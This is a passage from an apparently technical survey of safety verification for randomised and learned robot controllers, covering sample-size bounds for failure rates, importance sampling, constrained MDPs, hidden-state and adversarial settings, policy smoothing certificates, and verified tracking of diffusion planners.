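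Testing many candidate policies requires a further correction, as *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows. If 20 policies each fail in 1% of runs, and each must complete 299 runs without failure to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Requiring 597 safe runs from each reduces that chance to at most 5%.

These robot studies mostly measure task success. Their samples are far too small to support strong safety claims, since 50 safe runs in a row rule out only failure probabilities above about 5.8% at 95% confidence.

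### Where sampling stops

Sampled runs have finite length, and failure rates from short runs can't be extrapolated to long ones. For example, the car with badly aligned wheels, whose drift is unknown but constant, leaves the safe part of the road with probability 0.13 within 10 steps and 0.88 within 100 steps. Millions of 10-step runs would give a precise estimate of only the 10-step probability.

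The estimate is also an average over starting states. To rule out a failure probability of 1% or more for each of 1,000 chosen starting states at once, with 95% confidence, a tester needs 986 safe runs from each, or almost a million in total, and the result does not cover the states between them.

Rarer failures require more runs. At 10 seconds per run, the 3 million runs needed for a failure probability of one in a million take almost a year in real time. The probability of 10⁻⁸ that Zeng and colleagues cite would require about 95 years of runs, although a tester could divide them among many simulators.

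Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed if the tester knows where failures occur. When the toy car is 1 metre from the centre and its Gaussian action has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, it fails in one step only if the underlying standard normal draw z is at least 5. The tester can draw z from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead and weight each failure by exp(12.5 − 5z), the ratio of the two densities. A thousand draws then estimate the failure probability with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

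In a closed loop with a learned controller, the tester usually doesn't know which combinations of weights, actions and noise are dangerous. If the tester concentrates the samples on one type of failure and misses another, the estimated failure probability can be far too low even though its measured error is small.

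## When a random controller is safer than a fixed one

Randomness makes a controller harder to verify, so an engineer needs a reason to keep it. If the designer knows the system model, the controller sees the full state, and the only aim is a high reach-avoid probability, some deterministic controller does at least as well as any random one. Randomness can help only when one of these conditions fails.

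### Why some fixed controller is at least as good

If a controller draws its weights once per run, its reach-avoid probability is the average of P(w) over the posterior, where P(w) is the reach-avoid probability of the fixed controller with weights w. An average cannot exceed all the numbers being averaged, so at least one fixed controller does at least as well as the random one.

The proof does not identify that weight vector, and it need not be the posterior mean. In the dropout example with three units, the full network could steer the car off the safe part of the road even though every masked network was safe. A controller fixed at an arbitrary draw can also do much worse than the random controller, as some of Patil and colleagues' fixed noise vectors did.

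If the controller draws afresh at every step, the averaging takes place in each state. Let Q_k(x, u) be the reach-avoid probability if the controller applies action u in state x at step k and then continues as before. In a safe state outside the goal, the random controller's value is

V_k(x) = ∫ Q_k(x, u) π_k(u | x) du

The value V_k(x) is linear in the action distribution π_k, so some action u has Q_k(x, u) ≥ V_k(x). We fix such an action in every state, working backward from the last step to the first. No replacement lowers the value of any state, so the resulting deterministic controller is at least as good as the random one from every starting state. For example, the toy car with three actions failed within two steps from x = 1 with probability 0.018. Always steering left at x = 1 reduces this probability to zero.

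The actions in this proof can depend on the time step. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses the corresponding recursion for continuous systems, where a best action exists if the set of commands is compact and their effects vary continuously.

### Several requirements at once

The averaging argument works when controllers are compared on a single measure, but many tasks have more than one. Suppose a delivery robot has a careful mode, which succeeds with probability 0.99 and uses 10 units of energy, and a quick mode, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and uses 4. Average energy use must not exceed 7 units. Only the quick mode meets this limit by itself. A robot that chooses between the modes with a fair coin flip before each run uses 7 units on average and succeeds with probability 0.945.

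The gain exists only on average, because half the runs still have a success probability of 0.90. If the limit applied to every run, the coin flip would not be allowed. The robot could also alternate between the modes, which gives the same long-run averages without randomness.

Problems of this kind are called constrained Markov decision processes. The standard textbook, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Routledge, 1999), has a section on the number of randomisations. With finitely many states and actions and K limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy never has to randomise in more than K states, according to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted costs: with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic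 one.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants a more than 90% chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average travel time below 27 units. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but the commuter can do so by choosing once at random between always waiting for the train and giving up on it after two attempts. Main and Randour prove that for d objectives with finite averages, a random choice among at most d + 1 deterministic strategies can achieve anything that a random strategy can. They also prove that randomness is unnecessary when the objectives have a strict order of priority, such as safety always before cost.

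A joint chance constraint requires the whole run to be safe with at least a given probability, while the controller minimises its expected cost. Schmid and colleagues plot each deterministic controller as a point by its cost and safety. A random choice between two controllers can reach any point on the line between them, so two controllers are enough for the optimum. To find them, the method adds a penalty for unsafe runs to the expected cost. For a fixed penalty, dynamic programming finds a deterministic controller that minimises the total. Bisection then finds the lowest penalty that gives the required safety. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programmes, which give exact answers for finite systems, and extends the method to reach-avoid tasks.

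Here the randomness lowers cost but not risk. To meet a requirement of 0.99, the optimal policy might choose at random between a controller that is safe with probability 0.999 and one that is safe with probability 0.95. About 18% of runs would then use the second controller, which fails 50 times as often as the first. Both controllers also store one bit recording whether the run has been safe so far. After a violation, they minimise only cost, because the run can no longer count as safe. Schmid and colleagues themselves call such policies "controversial" for many applications, because they may choose actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action has a high cost.

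Picking one of a few fixed controllers at random at the start of a run adds little to the verifier's work, because the verifier can check each one separately and average the results.

### States that look the same

Randomness plays a different role when the controller cannot observe the full state. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with the goal in the middle and a wall at each end. The controller starts in the left or right cell with equal probability, and the two cells look identical to it. It has five steps, and at each one it moves left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is.

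| Controller | Success from the left | Success from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin once, then keeps that direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin at every step | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Moves right, then left | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A controller without memory or a clock can use only the first three rules. Flipping a coin at every step fails only if all five flips go the wrong way, which has probability 1/32. Drawing once per run is no better on average than the fixed rule, so a BNN that keeps its weights for the whole run would gain nothing here. A BNN that redraws its weights at every step could do almost as well as the coin flips.

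The last row shows that the controller needs memory more than randomness. If we draw the five flips before the run starts, 30 of the 32 possible sequences contain both directions and reach the goal from either side, and the other two reach it from only one side. A designer can pick one of the 30 and use it in every run, but the controller then needs a clock to track which move comes next. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of this. In a finite system with hidden states and no opponent, deterministic strategies that can use the whole history of observations are as powerful as random ones.

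A random controller can be safer than a fixed one even when it sees the full state, if it doesn't know how many steps remain. Suppose two steps remain. A patient move reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing, while a risky move reaches it with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes. Always choosing the patient move succeeds with probability 0.75, and always choosing the risky move succeeds with probability 0.80. Choosing the risky move with probability 2/3 at each step raises the chance of success to 0.817. A controller with a clock can make a patient move and then, if needed, a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.90.

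Randomness also helps only if the controller can recover from mistakes. If the corridor had a drop at each end instead of a wall, the first move would decide the run, and every controller would succeed with probability 0.5, whether or not it used randomness or memory.

Bacci and Parker list hidden states and multiple objectives among the reasons for using random policies. The loop they verify has no hidden states, a single objective and no opponent, so some deterministic policy is at least as safe as their random one.

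### An opponent who can predict the controller

The averaging argument assumes that the rest of the system does not react to the choice of controller, but an opponent who knows the controller does react. Suppose the toy car and an intruder choose between two lanes at the same moment and collide if they choose the same one. An intruder who knows the car's deterministic rule hits the car every time. If the car chooses its lane by a coin flip, it escapes half the time, but its probability of surviving five such encounters is still only about 0.03.

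Memory does not remove the need for randomness in such games. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the controller needs different actions in two states that it cannot tell apart, and its opponent sees everything. No deterministic controller can guarantee reaching the target, however much memory it has. A controller that chooses between the two actions with equal probability eventually reaches the target with probability 1, because it can try again after a wrong choice. Chatterjee and colleagues show that random strategies are more powerful than deterministic ones in every class of game they consider, except those without an opponent and those in which the players take turns and both see the full state.

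The draw also has to stay secret. An intruder who has watched a per-episode controller for a few steps may be able to work out its weights, and a random number generator gives no protection if the intruder knows its seed.

A guarantee for the worst starting state has the same mathematical form, because the starting state acts like an opponent's choice. Suppose one weight vector is safe only from the left half of the lane and another only from the right half. Either one alone has a worst-case safety probability of zero, while choosing between them with equal probability gives 0.5. A deterministic controller that picks the right weights based on the car's position is always safe. Randomness therefore helps only if the network cannot represent such a rule.

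### Noise as protection against sensor attacks

Randomness can also make a guarantee easier to obtain. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to protect a policy against an attacker who alters its observations. At every step, the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation before passing it to the network. Over the whole run, the square root of the sum of the attacker's squared changes cannot exceed a budget B. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 100 steps allows a change of 0.02 per step.

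Let p be the probability that the noisy controller completes a run safely without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, that probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.966 if the budget is half of σ, 0.908 if it equals σ, and 0.63 if it is twice σ. To bound the expected total reward, one applies the same reasoning to the probability that the reward exceeds each possible value.

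The formula does not use the network's weights, so the method works for networks of any size. The method estimates p from sampled runs, so the guarantee holds only with the confidence of that estimate.

Extending such certificates from single inputs to whole runs takes extra care, because an attacker can choose each change after seeing the earlier observations and actions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles this by treating the attack as a change to the distribution of observations instead of to the observations themselves. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes training a policy to enlarge the attack budget its certificate covers.

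The certificate applies only to noisy policies, so it does not show that the noise made the policy more robust. The same network without noise might resist attacks just as well, but this method could not prove it. The noise also makes safety harder to prove. If the toy car steers with u = −0.5·(x + δ) and δ has a standard deviation of 0.4, the command has a standard deviation of 0.2. That was already too much for the proof that cut off the Gaussian's tails, and sure safety is also impossible because δ is unbounded.

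### Sampled actions and most likely actions

Few experiments compare the safety of a trained policy when it samples its actions and when it always takes the most likely one. Gross and Spieker report four such comparisons on three policies, and sampling was not safer in any of them. In three, the two versions gave the same result to the reported precision, including a second test on Freeway, in which the chicken returns to its starting position with probability 1 either way. In Crazy Climber, the sampled version was certain to collide, while the other version never did. This is weak evidence about policies in general, because Gross and Spieker trained each policy once, with the same random seed.

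If an engineer verified the Crazy Climber policy using only its most likely actions and then deployed it with sampling, the proof would be correct but would leave out 80% of the states that the deployed controller can reach. For Avoidance, it would leave out 96%.

A safety proof for the deterministic version of a policy, which always takes the most likely action, can be used to bound the failure probability of the sampled version. If the deterministic version is certain to stay safe for N steps and the policy picks a different action with probability at most ε in each state, the sampled version fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. Over 100 steps, this bound is 0.095 for ε = 0.001 and 0.63 for ε = 0.01. It is useless for a Gaussian policy, because a sampled action almost never equals the mean exactly, so the verifier has to use a tube of reachable states instead.

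A guarantee proved for the sampled policy may also fail once sampling is switched off. In the corridor, a policy that moves right with probability 0.51 at each step succeeds with probability 0.969, but its deterministic version always moves right and succeeds with probability 0.5. A proof that covers every action the policy might take holds for the most likely action, but it may not hold for the mean action, which can lie between two safe ranges.

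### Keeping the randomness and limiting the burden

An engineer who needs randomness can limit it so that no draw can cause an accident. One way is to restrict the controller, in training and in use, to sampling from a verified set, such as Lechner and colleagues' safe weight set or a state-dependent range of safe actions. Alternatively, the controller can act deterministically and use the spread of its posterior only to trigger a fallback, as in Michelmore and colleagues' driving tests.

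A third design leaves the random part unverified and checks a small controller that follows its plans. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) applies this design to planners that generate a whole path at random, such as diffusion models. These planners often have millions of parameters, while verification tools for control loops can handle a few hundred neurons. In the paper's tests, the computed tube of reachable states grew without limit even for a planner with 756 neurons, although the simulated runs stayed close together.

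The tracking controller has at most 100 neurons, and often two layers of eight. It takes as input the difference between the current state and the next few points of the plan, and steers the system towards those points. Once the planner has produced a plan, the plan is fixed, so the verification problem no longer involves randomness. Bound propagation then computes a tube that contains every run of the tracking loop, for all starting states in a small box and all disturbances up to a fixed size. If the tube avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal, tracking that plan is surely safe for the length of the plan.

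Before deployment, the program samples many plans and builds a library of those that have a safe tube, because a single verified plan would discard the planner's variety. During operation, the planner generates a new plan, and the controller tracks the closest stored plan. For a simulated quadcopter that could fly above or below an obstacle, two stored plans were enough to imitate the planner well, and the imitation error fell as the library grew.

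Nath and colleagues compared the planners with and without the tracking controller on a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. Flow matching, a method related to diffusion, learns to transform random noise into a plan along a continuous path.

| Planner | Plans sampled | Safe when executed directly | Safe with the tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
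| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |

With the library, they certify 100% safety for the same starting states, but this figure covers only the plans that passed the check, while the 94.4% covers every plan the planner produced. Filtering plans matters most when the planner is bad. When a vision-language model planned waypoints for a wheeled robot from an image and a text prompt, tracking its unfiltered plans was safe in only 16% of 50 trials, compared with 100% with the library.

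Computing the tubes for 100-step plans took about 100 seconds for the wheeled robot, 123 seconds on average for the planar quadcopter and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional quadcopter with 12 state variables. Nath and colleagues also ran a million simulations of one unsafe plan and found only seven collisions, while its tube touched the obstacle at once. They describe this overlap as certifying that a collision is possible. The simulated collisions do prove that, but the overlap alone shows only that the safety proof failed, because a tube can contain states that no run reaches.

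The guarantee depends on the system model, the limit on the disturbances and the obstacle map. If the obstacles move, the program can check the stored tubes against the new map in about 0.12 seconds, without recomputing them. The randomness adds no safety in this design, since tracking one stored plan in every run would be just as safe. It preserves the planner's range of behaviour, but the verifier has to compute one tube per stored plan.
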